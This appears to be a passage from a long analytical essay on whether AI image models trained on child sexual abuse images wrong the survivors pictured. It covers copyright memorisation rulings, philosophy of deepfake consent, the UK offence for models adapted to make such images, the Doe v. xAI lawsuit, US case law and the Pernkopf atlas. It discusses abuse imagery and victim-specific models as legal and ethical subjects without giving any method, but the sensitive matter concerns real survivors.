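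OpenAI also relied on a German exception that permits copying for text and data mining. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to the copies made in preparing training data, but not to the copy in the model.

The two courts answered different questions about different facts. In Munich, GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular lyrics. In London, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains, the parties agreed that the weights store no visual information from any training picture. The judge had to decide only whether such a model could still be an infringing copy because of how developers made it. She might have faced the Munich question if Getty had shown Stable Diffusion reproducing one of its photographs from a caption.

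The London agreement is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Nasr and colleagues had recovered near-copies of about a hundred pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion, and about a third of those pictures carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use. The recovered pictures may not have included any of Getty's. But the judge's finding that these weights store no copies came from the parties' agreement, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a scientific result.

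Both rulings are under appeal. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and according to Tobitt she said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* confirms that OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

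On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber went further in a ruling against Suno, whose model generates music. According to PPC Land, the judges ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters inside its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. In an earlier American case about a language model trained on books, *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court did not consider whether the weights were copies. Taylor Wessing explains that it considered memorisation only as a risk that outputs would compete with the books.

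### What a copyright test can settle for the person pictured

Some copyright experts reject the Munich approach. According to Pinsent Masons, they argue that a model holds information only in atomised form and puts it together in response to a request. But an ordinary digital photograph is also stored as numbers, which a program assembles into a picture when someone opens the file. Storing a stolen photograph in compressed form would not entitle anyone to keep it.

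A better objection is that some of the picture may come from the request. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a long enough search for the right input can make a model produce almost any picture, memorised or not. Most of the picture then comes from the search. The short questions in the Munich case contained almost none of the lyrics, so the words must have come from the weights. The same reasoning applies to Ann Graham Lotz's portrait, since her name alone doesn't specify the lighting or the tilt of her head. So a model contains a photograph if it reliably reproduces the photograph from a request that carries little information about it. This test doesn't depend on copyright, so a survivor could use it too.

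She could not simply bring her own copyright claim, though, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, which for most abuse images means the abuser. A woman who took an intimate picture of herself would own the copyright, but a woman whose partner took a similar picture without her knowledge would not, although her complaint about the model is at least as strong. In the Getty case, the people in the agency's photographs had no part in the lawsuit.

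The Munich court dismissed GEMA's one claim based on personal rights, but this doesn't count against people in photographs. The claim was about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong people, not anyone's image (PwC Deutschland, *LG München*, 2025).

Getty's appeal could matter more to a survivor than the Munich ruling does. Tobitt reports that Getty now argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if no copy exists. If the Court of Appeal agrees, British law would treat a model as infringing because of how developers made it, even if none of the pictures survive in it. Memorisation is so rare that most survivors could complain only that developers made the model from their images without consent, and Getty's argument is close to that complaint. The rule would still be about copyright owners and based on the wording of one statute, but it would show that a legal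 system can object to a product because of how it was made, without having to find the misused material in it.

Copyright also concerns copies of a particular photograph, while the person pictured may care about something else. A model that memorised only the wallpaper behind her might contain part of the photographer's work but nothing of her. She may mind far more if a model can produce new pictures of her face in scenes that never took place, even though that model may contain no photograph.

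## Deepfake pornography: which people an image or a model is of

A deepfake is a photograph or video altered with AI so that a real person appears to do something they never did. The name comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces on the performers' bodies. According to *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen 2022), neither the actresses nor the performers had consented. Each video has two sources, one woman's face and another woman's body, and it isn't obvious whether its maker wrongs one of them or both. An image model raises the same problem on a much larger scale, because it has billions of sources.

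Rini and Cohen argue that deepfake pornography treats both women, the one whose face is used and the one whose body is used, as interchangeable parts. The figure on the screen has no will of her own, because she is a composite who does whatever the maker chooses. They call this virtual domination. The idea explains well what is degrading about the videos, but the composite isn't a real person and can't have a complaint. To know which real people do, we need an account of what makes a picture a picture of someone, and Benn offers one.

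### Consent to an image

Benn asks what complaint the person pictured has against the making of the image. The usual objections to pornography, that it corrupts viewers, encourages sexual violence or harms women as a group, don't give that person a complaint of their own. Carl Öhman, whom Benn quotes, wrote in 2020 that people who watch deepfakes are arguably contributing to the degradation of women in society. Benn has a lot of sympathy for these objections, but they would apply equally to a pornographic picture of a woman who doesn't exist. If they were the only objections, the actress could complain only as any other woman could. They also depend on evidence about the effects of pornography, which researchers have struggled to establish.

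Benn argues that abuse in front of the camera is only part of the complaint against sexual photographs of children. Some of these photographs record no abusive act, and taking them still wrongs the child. So a deepfake made from a school photograph may wrong the child even though nobody has to abuse the child to make it.

Her explanation is that making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent, and that consent to an act is not consent to an image of it. A landlord who secretly films a couple having consensual sex in a rented flat wrongs them. Conversely, it can be right to photograph a war crime, although the crime itself is wrong. Since children can't consent to sexual images, every such image of a child wrongs that child, whether it was made with a camera or a computer.

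Benn considers two rival explanations, defamation and privacy. A deepfake does give a false impression of someone, but defamation requires a falsehood that makes the person look depraved or ridiculous, and an abuse image doesn't make the child look like either. A fake of an adult would also be objectionable even if it showed sex that nobody in her society looks down on. Privacy seems closer, but a maker who starts from a public photograph and invents the rest learns nothing about the person's private life. Benn also thinks that real invasions of privacy are wrong because they happen without consent, since we let people into our private lives all the time.

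### The face and the body

For Benn, a picture can be of you through likeness or through a material connection. She uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show why likeness alone may not be enough. An ant crawling over sand accidentally traces a caricature of Winston Churchill, but it has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, so its drawing isn't of him. A material connection can matter without any likeness. Susan Sontag thought we would probably prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another fine portrait by Holbein.

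The maker of the deepfake wrongs both the actress whose face is used and the performer whose body is used. The actress is identifiable, and her likeness comes from photographs of her. The performer may be unrecognisable, even to herself, but the camera recorded her body. She agreed to make the original film, but by Benn's reasoning that consent doesn't extend to a new one with another woman's face. Benn also thinks that the more an image resembles you, the stronger your claim, which gives the actress the stronger complaint.

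Adrienne de Ruiter argued in 2021 that deepfakes are not wrong in themselves, and that the most distinctive wrong lies in portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. This explains the actress's complaint well, but Benn's material connection better explains the performer's, since the film already portrayed her having sex.

Benn rejects the objection that a deepfake is too heavily altered to count as a picture of either woman, because photographers have always altered photographs. Victorian studios combined negatives, removed freckles and slimmed waists, and a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, leaving no unaltered original. Nobody thinks a filter on a pornographic photograph removes the need for consent.

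Starting from an innocent picture doesn't excuse the maker of a deepfake. Benn adopts Michael Rea's definition, on which a picture is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. A beach photograph becomes pornography when someone posts it on a hard-core site, and it then needs consent that it didn't need before. Accepting a website's terms doesn't give that consent. Few people read the terms or can realistically refuse them, and Benn doubts that anyone can give open-ended consent to sexual images of themselves. Parents can't consent for a child either, although they may consent to the child's surgery.

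### Räsänen's dilemma

Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that lack of consent can't explain why pornographic deepfakes are especially bad. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic deepfakes of her. A fake video of her eating an apple would also be made without her consent, but hardly anyone would think it as bad. Since the videos differ only in that one is sexual, something about sex must explain why that one is worse.

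Räsänen thinks this is awkward for people who see nothing wrong with OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual pictures and videos of themselves. They tend to say that sex is no big deal, but if they are right, the pornographic fake is no worse than the apple video. If sex is a big deal, because it should be private and an expression of love, then selling it to thousands of subscribers is wrong too. Räsänen claims only that people can't consistently accept OnlyFans and condemn the fakes, and defends neither the fakes nor a ban on sex work.

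The philosopher Fiona Woollard answers an older version of this dilemma, about rape and casual sex, by arguing that forcing sex on someone is worse than other coercion because sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds. Räsänen replies that sexual autonomy could matter more only if sex is special, in which case OnlyFans violates what is special about it. This assumes that sex is special because it ought to be private and romantic, but it may instead be special because it matters so much that people decide about it for themselves. Diaries are similar in that a man who publishes his own diary does nothing wrong, while a thief who publishes it does something much worse than if he had published the man's shopping list.

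Räsänen is right, though, that lack of consent alone doesn't tell us how serious a wrong is. Almost nobody whose picture is in a web-scale training set consented to its use there. If lack of consent were an abuse survivor's only complaint, her complaint would be no more serious than that of a man whose holiday snapshot is in the same set. Benn can explain the difference, because she thinks sexual images require consent in a special way. She also thinks that distributing a sexual image requires consent, in addition to the consent required for taking it. A developer who copies a survivor's photograph into a training set therefore wrongs her again, whatever the model later produces. But the copying ends, so this doesn't yet show that the finished model wrongs her.

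### Where a photograph stops being a source

In a footnote, Benn says that if someone uses an image generator to make pornography in which you are identifiable, you can object just as the actress can. She adds that if the chain between people and the pictures made from their photographs never broke, everyone whose photographs helped train a model could object to any pornography made with it.

This is hard to accept, because a woman who generated sexual pictures of herself would need permission from hundreds of millions of strangers, including the man with the holiday snapshot. Benn doesn't commit herself to this conclusion. Her one-pixel example suggests that the chain breaks somewhere, and the way models learn suggests where.

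Face-swap software takes photographs of an actress and puts her features into a particular video. Editing an uploaded photograph of her with an image generator is similar, since the photograph goes directly into the output. In a general model, each training picture has a tiny effect on the weights that merges with the effects of billions of others, so usually nothing in an output comes from her in particular. Deleting the pictures doesn't remove a person's connection to the output, since a model trained on twenty pictures of one woman can still produce her face after all twenty are deleted.

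An output can be treated as being of a particular woman if it has something of hers, such as her face or a scar, that it would have lacked without her photographs in the training set. This test is better than asking whether the output would have been different at all, because almost any change to the weights could alter an output a little, which would make everyone in the training set a source of every output. Most people in a large training set don't meet the better test. Someone whose photograph the model has memorised does, as does a celebrity whose face the model has learned from many captioned photographs. So one model can be of a few people in its training set without being of the rest.

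Benn discusses the similar case of a photographer, who is as much a cause of a photograph as the person in it, though the photograph isn't of the photographer. She sets aside whether a purely causal link of this kind could ever require consent. But she thinks people could reasonably be horrified by some uses of what they have made, for example if pictures they had posted of tidy playrooms turned up as backgrounds in abuse imagery. A survivor whose photograph had a minute influence on a general model has at least as much reason to be horrified. That isn't enough to give the survivor a claim over every picture the model makes, and Benn's argument, as it stands, doesn't support one.

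### Models of one person

Fine-tuning a general model on a few pictures of one woman can produce a model that is of her in both of Benn's senses. Its outputs then have her face because it was trained on her photographs, and anyone who knows her can recognise her in the outputs.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, has found such models of abuse victims. According to the British government's factsheet on its new offence, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the hotline found one web page linking to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. The hotline also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the factsheet, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that it had identified 13 the year before. The IWF has since announced that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

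These numbers count what one hotline found, and some of the growth may come from better searching. The 128 names matter more here because the people who made these models knew whose photographs they were using, and anyone who downloads a model under the victim's name knows whom it depicts. Developers of general models may not know whose photographs their models were trained on.

Hash lists give these survivors little protection because the lists can't match newly generated images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that such images may distort survivors' memories of the abuse.

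Benn's argument doesn't show that someone wrongs a survivor merely by keeping a model of her. As with a stencil of her face, the answer depends on whether it is wrong to keep such a thing. Suppose a man secretly takes a mould of a woman's face so that he can cast sexual figures of her. He wrongs her by taking the mould, before he has cast anything, and he continues to wrong her for as long as he keeps it. If she found out, she would want it destroyed, and his promise to leave it in the cupboard wouldn't satisfy her.

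An unused file made to imitate one woman seems to be more than a danger to her, because it has something of hers in it, unlike a knife in the hands of someone who dislikes her. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, gives another reason to think so. Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake wrongs people by subverting their authority over how others may use their image, whether or not it harms them, and proposes a right against "algorithmic conscription" of one's identity. Such a file looks like conscription even while nobody is running it. A general model with her photograph somewhere in its training set is a much weaker case, because it doesn't imitate her.

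The purpose of the model matters too. If a woman lets a friend train a model on her pictures to make birthday cards, he doesn't wrong her by keeping it, even though someone else could misuse the file. If he then uses it to make sexual pictures of her, he needs her consent to that use, which she hasn't given. No consent or harmless purpose could excuse keeping a model built to produce abuse images of a named child, and anyone who keeps one wrongs that child for as long as they have it.

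### What the law covers

In the United States, whether an image depicts a real person can determine whether it is a crime to possess it. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the Constitution protects people who keep AI-generated child abuse images privately at home if the images depict no real person (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). The judge was uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it.

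The American statutory definition that Benn discusses counts a child as identifiable if people could recognise the child by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. Benn finds this too narrow, partly because some features are known only to people close to the child. The definition also appears to leave out material connections. A survivor could argue that a generated image of an unrecognisable child is partly of her because the model learned from her photograph. For the reasons above, that argument would be hard to win about a general model.

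UK law already made it a crime to make, possess or share AI-generated child abuse images, but not to possess a model specially adapted to produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates that offence for England and Wales. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" for creating such images. The term includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Part 5 of the Act contains matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. In late August 2026, none of the three offences was yet in force.

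Possessing the model is enough for this offence, so the prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone generated a picture. But the offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for, and the government says in its factsheet that it "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence covers a model adapted to produce abuse images, even if it depicts no real child, but it doesn't cover a general model just because its training set included such images. Parliament therefore hasn't decided whether a general model wrongs the survivors whose photographs helped to train it.

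The police can enforce separate offences against people who make or supply tools for creating fake intimate images more generally. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives guidance on these offences.

The defences to the child abuse offence depend heavily on what the holder knows. Someone who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was has a defence. So does someone who received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. An internet company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. It loses that protection if it finds out and leaves the file up, even though it had no part in making the model.

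## A survivor's lawsuit against xAI over training images

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that it trained its image tools on pictures of her abuse. She filed the suit under the name Jane Doe in the federal court for the Northern District of California. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which can also generate and edit pictures. SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. The suit is a proposed class action, meaning that Doe is suing on behalf of a large group but can't represent it until a judge approves the group. Her allegations are unproven.

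### Jane Doe and Masha's Law

Images of Doe's abuse, which began when she was very young, have circulated online since at least the early 2000s, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. Her lawyers say that police have sent hundreds of thousands of files to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that the hashes (digital fingerprints) of her images are well known. The FBI still tells her when images of her turn up, through its notification programme for identified victims.

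She is suing under section 2255 of Title 18 of the United States Code, known as Masha's Law. Congress created this right to sue in 1986 and strengthened it in 2006, in a reform named after Masha Allen, whose adoptive father had circulated images of her abuse. The old wording covered "any minor" who was a victim. Since 2006, anyone who was a victim of a listed federal crime as a minor can sue over a resulting personal injury, even if she suffers the injury as an adult. The listed crimes include producing, distributing and possessing CSAM. Congress amended the law in 2018, which CyberScoop mistakenly gives as the year it was created, so that a survivor can claim either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000. In 2022 Congress abolished the time limit for claims that had not already expired.

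If Doe can prove that xAI committed one of the listed crimes by training on her images, it won't matter that the training is over, so she doesn't need to prove a continuing wrong. The Colorado man with solvents under his house did, because he had sued too late over a completed one.

But the crimes that might apply require knowledge. A company that unknowingly trained on her images may have wronged her, as an accidental trespasser wrongs a landowner, without breaking this law. One of her lawyers, Sarah London, accused xAI of "knowingly training its models on images of the horrific abuse she suffered", according to Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*.

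### What supports the training claim

Doe alleges that the dataset xAI used to build Grok's image tools included known images of her abuse, and that xAI also trains on Grok's own output. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which Grok makes new abuse images and then learns from them.

Her lawyers give little detail to support either allegation. They assert that images with her long-established hashes were in the dataset but barely explain how they know. Outsiders can't check because xAI hasn't published its training data. The lawyers in a separate suit, *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), quote xAI's December 2024 announcement of its image model Aurora, which mentions only "billions of examples from the internet".

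Doe's lawyers argue that xAI has probably trained on abuse images, because its terms of service let it train on anything people post on X, Musk's social media platform, and people have posted such images there. The same reasoning applies to Grok's own pictures, which xAI's policy also makes available for training. But the terms show only that xAI could have used this material. It may have filtered out the abuse images first, and Doe's older images should have been among the easiest to catch, since their hashes have been known for years. If xAI didn't check for those hashes, it failed to take a very basic precaution. A hash list would do much less to keep Grok from being trained on abuse images it has just made, because new pictures aren't on the list.

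The new pictures of Doe don't prove that xAI trained on images of her. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated abuse images of her, according to the complaint as reported in AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). But Grok can edit pictures that users upload, so it could produce such images even if xAI had never trained on pictures of her. CyberScoop also reports an allegation that hashes of her images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok. An edited upload would explain this best, since perceptual hashes can survive light edits. A match would be strong evidence of training only if the user had typed a request and uploaded nothing, because the model could then have got the picture only from its weights.

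The best evidence would be xAI's own records. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so Doe may be able to get them if the case gets that far. Engineers can also run statistical tests for whether an image was in a training set, though these tests have problems.

### Whether the remedy would reach the weights

Doe wants damages and an injunction to stop Grok from making more sexual deepfakes and abuse images. She also asks the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds, according to AFP. Gizmodo reports that the order would cover unpublished pictures that xAI could train on. None of these reports mentions a request to delete the model.

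This is surprising, because her lawyers argue that removing the pictures isn't enough. They write that if abuse images entered the training data, "its influence likely will persist and contribute to future abusive outputs", and that the harm can't count as resolved while Grok can still make such content. The lawyers could have asked for more, since American regulators have made companies delete models built from wrongly obtained data. An injunction might still affect the weights indirectly if xAI had to retrain Grok to comply. But xAI might comply by blocking requests and screening outputs, which would leave the weights as they are.

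An order to destroy illegal material might also cover the weights themselves. Federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image", so nobody can escape prosecution by keeping a picture in encoded form. Weights that reliably reproduce an abuse photograph from a short request might fit this definition, but weights that produce it only after a long search for the right input should not.

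The proposed class is also narrower than the training claim. It covers people in the United States whose childhood images Grok altered into CSAM, according to *Doe v. xAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT. If that is right, the class excludes survivors whose pictures went into the training set but whom Grok never depicted.

### What xAI has answered

The company did not reply to CyberScoop, and SpaceX did not immediately reply to AFP. Hetzscholdt gives 25 November as the date of the first case-management conference, where a judge sets the timetable. No ruling on Doe's allegations and no answer from xAI to the training claim had been reported by early December 2026.

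xAI has mostly blamed users for Grok's outputs. In January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok and that it would refuse illegal requests. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate abuse images (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). By the end of August, it had sued two users and claimed to have helped in the arrest of at least 244 people, according to Gizmodo. Users decide what to request, and some posted abuse images on X, but they didn't decide what xAI would train on, so blaming them doesn't answer the part of Doe's case about training.

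xAI has been more active in court in another suit over Grok's sexual deepfakes, mostly of adults. It asked the judge to move the case to Texas, to pause it, and to stop the plaintiffs from using pseudonyms. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the judge let them keep the pseudonyms, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that he refused the other two requests. The pseudonyms would matter even more to Doe, because suing under her own name would tell everyone who has seen her images who she is.

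### The suit against xAI and Stability AI

Three young women and girls from Tennessee had already sued xAI in the same court on 16 March 2026. According to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), a man took real photographs of them, some from social media, turned them into abuse images with an app that used xAI's technology, and traded the results online. Their suit rests mainly on what the tools produced, so they do not need to prove anything about the training set.

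The plaintiffs argue that xAI itself produced the abuse images. A user types a request but controls none of the steps by which the model refines static into a picture, so their lawyers call the result "the model's own creation". On this theory, xAI produced, possessed and distributed CSAM, which gives the plaintiffs three claims under Masha's Law. Their ten other claims include defective design and public nuisance. One of the ten relies on a federal trafficking statute that covers people who knowingly benefit from a trafficking venture. This claim is close to the complaint that a company is profiting from a wrong against the person pictured.

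Image models retain almost none of their training pictures, so the complaint's description of Grok's network as "storing billions of files" is a poor one. The case doesn't depend on it, because the man supplied the photographs himself.

American courts have accepted that editing an innocent photograph can injure the child in it. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer working as an expert witness for the defence in criminal trials had altered stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to show that such images could be faked. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl under Masha's Law, even though he had no sexual purpose.

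On 14 July the plaintiffs added two women, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, and a second defendant, Stability AI, to the March suit. The stepfather of the Wyoming woman had used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her as a child, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

The claim against Stability AI does involve training. Lieff Cabraser says the company trained early models "on a dataset known to contain CSAM". If that dataset is LAION-5B, the claim needs to specify when this was known, because LAION's lead engineer had warned of the risk before Stable Diffusion came out, but Thiel did not confirm the presence of CSAM until afterwards. The lawyers also allege that Stability AI made a later version safer, then dropped the stronger restrictions after finding that the version was unpopular.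 Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong".

Even here, the plaintiffs use the training mainly to show that Stability AI was careless. The class suing the company is made up of people whose childhood pictures someone turned into explicit images using apps built on its models. A survivor whose photograph was in LAION-5B belongs to the class only if this also happened to her.

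### Why each circulation counts as an injury

Doe's argument draws on the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that a seller can injure a child he never met. Paul Ferber, a bookshop owner, sold two films of children to an undercover police officer. He argued that the First Amendment protected the sale unless the films were legally obscene. The Court unanimously rejected this. One reason was that sales pay for further abuse. Another was that the films are a lasting record of what happened to the children, and "the harm to the child is exacerbated by their circulation".

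In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended this to people who merely keep such pictures at home. It reasoned that the pictures' "continued existence causes the child victims continuing harm" by haunting them for years.

*Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned how much one possessor of abuse images owes the victim. The victim, whom the courts called Amy, was eight and nine when her uncle abused her and photographed the abuse. She had been recovering until, at 17, she learned that the pictures were circulating online. She put her losses at nearly $3.4 million, including almost $3 million in lost income and about half a million for future treatment. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 abuse images, two of which showed her. She had never met him, and thousands of other people had probably seen the pictures of her abuse.

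The trial court awarded her nothing, because nobody could show what part of her losses Paroline had caused. The appeals court made him liable for all of them. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that he owed an amount, neither severe nor token, that reflected his relative role in causing her losses. Judges could consider how many offenders there had been and were likely to be, how many of her images he had, and whether he had passed them on.

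If Amy's losses were divided equally among 1,000 offenders, each would owe about $3,400. Among 20,000, each would owe $170, and Amy would have to collect from all of them to recover in full. In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 for each convicted offender. Masha's Law avoids the division by awarding a fixed $150,000, so 2,000 successful class members would together be owed $300 million.

Amy appeared in only two of Paroline's images, but the Court asked how much he had contributed to her losses, not what share of his collection showed her. By the same reasoning, xAI could owe Doe a good deal even if, as a developer might argue, her picture was one in billions and her images barely changed the weights.

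Amy told the court that because her images were circulating, she lived in fear that someone would recognise her, and wrote that "the crime has never really stopped and will never really stop". When the Canadian Centre surveyed 150 survivors for a 2017 report, nearly 70% worried about being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30 said that this had happened. About two thirds said that distribution affected them differently from the abuse itself because it never ends. The respondents were volunteers, so other survivors may feel differently, but the fear of recognition is not limited to people who are suing.

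Notifications tell a survivor about a new case in which she may be able to claim compensation, but also remind her that another stranger has had her pictures. Doe has chosen to receive them and has had a great many, but her lawyers say that the notice about AI-generated images still shocked her and traumatised her again. The plaintiffs in the March suit expect to live with "the constant anxiety of not knowing" whether people they meet have seen the images.

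### Whether training is like viewing, possessing or distributing

Courts developed these rules for people who view, keep or share pictures. To train on a photograph, a developer first downloads and stores it, at least briefly. That is possession in the ordinary sense, and if the developer knows what the file is, Doe's complaint against the developer is much like her complaint against any collector. That complaint ends when the developer deletes the file, unless the model has memorised the photograph.

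Training is less like viewing. Amy suffered because she knew that people were looking at her, whereas a program can train on an image without anyone seeing it or later recognising her. But training does use what the photograph shows, unlike a courier who carries it in a sealed package. Someone may reasonably object to being used in this way even if no one sees her, just as a homeowner may object to a stranger napping in the house without leaving a trace. Doe also knows, or believes, that xAI used her images to build a product that huge numbers of people use every day, which could distress her much as knowing about the viewers distressed Amy.

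Distributing a general model doesn't distribute her photograph if the model hasn't memorised it. Ferber's point about money hardly applies either, since a developer who scrapes the web pays nothing to abusers. But if a model can make new, recognisable abuse images of her, every such image adds to what is circulating, and she has to fear pictures of things that never happened as well as copies of the old ones.

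*Ferber* and *Paroline* therefore help Doe most with Grok's outputs. Under those decisions, each new act injures her again, which is different from one act continuing. To argue that keeping the weights is itself a continuing injury, she would do better to cite *Osborne*, where the harm came from the continued existence of a record. But most weights aren't a record of any particular child's abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues go further and treat abuse images in the training data as evidence of revictimisation "within the underlying architecture" of some image tools. Many survivors may feel that way, but the claim still needs an explanation of how a photograph that left almost no trace in a model goes on injuring the child in it, apart from what she knows about its use.

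### Images that show no real child

The Seventh Circuit decided *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) on 25 August, the day before Doe filed her suit. The ruling protects people who privately keep AI-made abuse images of no real person. Prosecutors had charged a Wisconsin man with producing, distributing and possessing images they say he made with Stable Diffusion, and with sending some to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects keeping obscene material at home. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) reports that the appeals court agreed.

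The ruling gives xAI little support because Doe is a real person, and *Osborne* still allows the government to ban private possession of abuse images of real children. A company's servers also aren't a private home. The Supreme Court also remarked in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which bound the appeals court, that altered pictures of real children are closer to the films in *Ferber* than to wholly invented images.

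These decisions are worse for a survivor whose only complaint is about training, because the courts consider whether a picture shows a real child, not whose pictures the model learned from. The Supreme Court protected invented images in 2002 partly because such material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". But someone who trains a model on abuse images has used real victims to produce whatever it makes. The appeals court seems to have seen the problem, since IJR's *Appeals Court Rules AI Child Porn Legal in Homes* reports that Judge John Lee noted that some AI-generated images originate in real abuse material.

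Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. In doing so, the Court could let governments ban images from any model trained on real abuse material, whoever the images show. That would give some recognition to survivors whose images were in the training set, but it would treat pictures that owe almost nothing to those images as if they were made from them. Prosecutors would also have to prove what was in the training set, which Doe has not yet done.

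## The Pernkopf atlas and NudeNet: using what was wrongly made

American courts ask whether an image shows a real child, but seldom whether someone used real victims to make a product. Doctors have argued since the 1980s about one such product, the Pernkopf atlas of anatomy. Its artists almost certainly painted some plates from the bodies of people executed under the Nazis, and surgeons still consult it.

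### The atlas and the bodies

Eduard Pernkopf, an anatomist at the University of Vienna, began the atlas in 1933, the year he joined the Nazi Party. He dissected bodies layer by layer, and a small team of artists painted what he uncovered. Belviso, Paternostro and Ribatti (2026), in *Eduard Pernkopf’s Atlas*, explain that he wanted each plate to match the dissected body, while other anatomists often simplified the anatomy for students. In 1938 he became dean of the medical school and required the staff to prove their "Aryan" descent and swear loyalty to Hitler. Two weeks later the school dismissed its Jewish teachers, as Hartsock and Beckman (2019) recount in *A Human Paradox*.

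Doctors around the world used the atlas for decades without knowing any of this. In the 1990s Howard Israel, an oral surgeon in New York, and William Seidelman, a Canadian physician, pressed the university to find out whose bodies the plates showed and asked for a public commemoration of any victims. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial authority, supported them. They wanted the book to stay in print with an account of its history in every edition, although the publisher had stopped printing it in 1994.

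The university's historians reported in 1998 that Pernkopf's institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people between 1938 and 1945. Yee, Zubovic and colleagues (2019) note in *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* that more than half of the executions in Vienna were for political reasons. There were 526 verdicts of "high treason", which could mean anything from active opposition to a minor crime. Eight of the dead were Jewish, though some accounts say seven because the family of one claimed the body. The historians found no evidence that the institute had taken bodies from the concentration camps near Vienna.

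It is less certain which plates show these people. The atlas has 791 illustrations, and the artists made about half of them before 1938 or after 1945. Yee and colleagues write that 41 plates definitely show executed people and that the origin of about 350 others is unclear. Belviso and colleagues are more cautious: they think the evidence strongly supports that Pernkopf used executed people for at least some of his dissections, but that researchers cannot always match a plate to a body. The institute kept many of the bodies for several years after the war, so some postwar plates may show them too.

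The historians worked without the institute's registers of bodies, which they believed a bomb had destroyed in 1945. In the summer of 2019, people tidying the anatomy library found most of the volumes. Schaukal and Bauer (2026) report in *Die Leichenbücher des Wiener Anatomischen Instituts (1924–1959)* that the registers run from 1924 until well after the war, with a gap between January 1940 and 1942. Each entry gives a name, an age, and the date and place of death, and some entries note that the person was executed. Researchers may now be able to name many more of the dead, but they probably won't be able to learn from the registers whose body a painter was working from on a given day.

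### May a surgeon open it?

Yee and colleagues describe an operation on a 50-year-old woman who rated her knee pain at nine out of ten and was prepared to lose the leg to end it. Her surgeon, a leading nerve expert whom Hartsock and Beckman identify as Susan Mackinnon of Washington University in St. Louis, could not find the nerve causing the pain. Mackinnon had owned Pernkopf's atlas since 1982 and had known about the controversy for years. She put the relevant plate on a screen in the operating room, completed the operation, and credited the atlas with its success.

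Mackinnon and Andrew Yee asked Joseph Polak, a rabbi who had survived two concentration camps as a child, whether doctors may use such pictures. He answered in a ruling known as the Vienna Protocol. Polak (2017), in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains*, starts from the rule in Jewish law that nobody may benefit from a dead body, and he thinks it would normally cover the plates. But Jewish law generally lets people break a prohibition to save a life, so most authorities would permit surgeons to use the atlas for that purpose, and some would permit it for teaching medicine.

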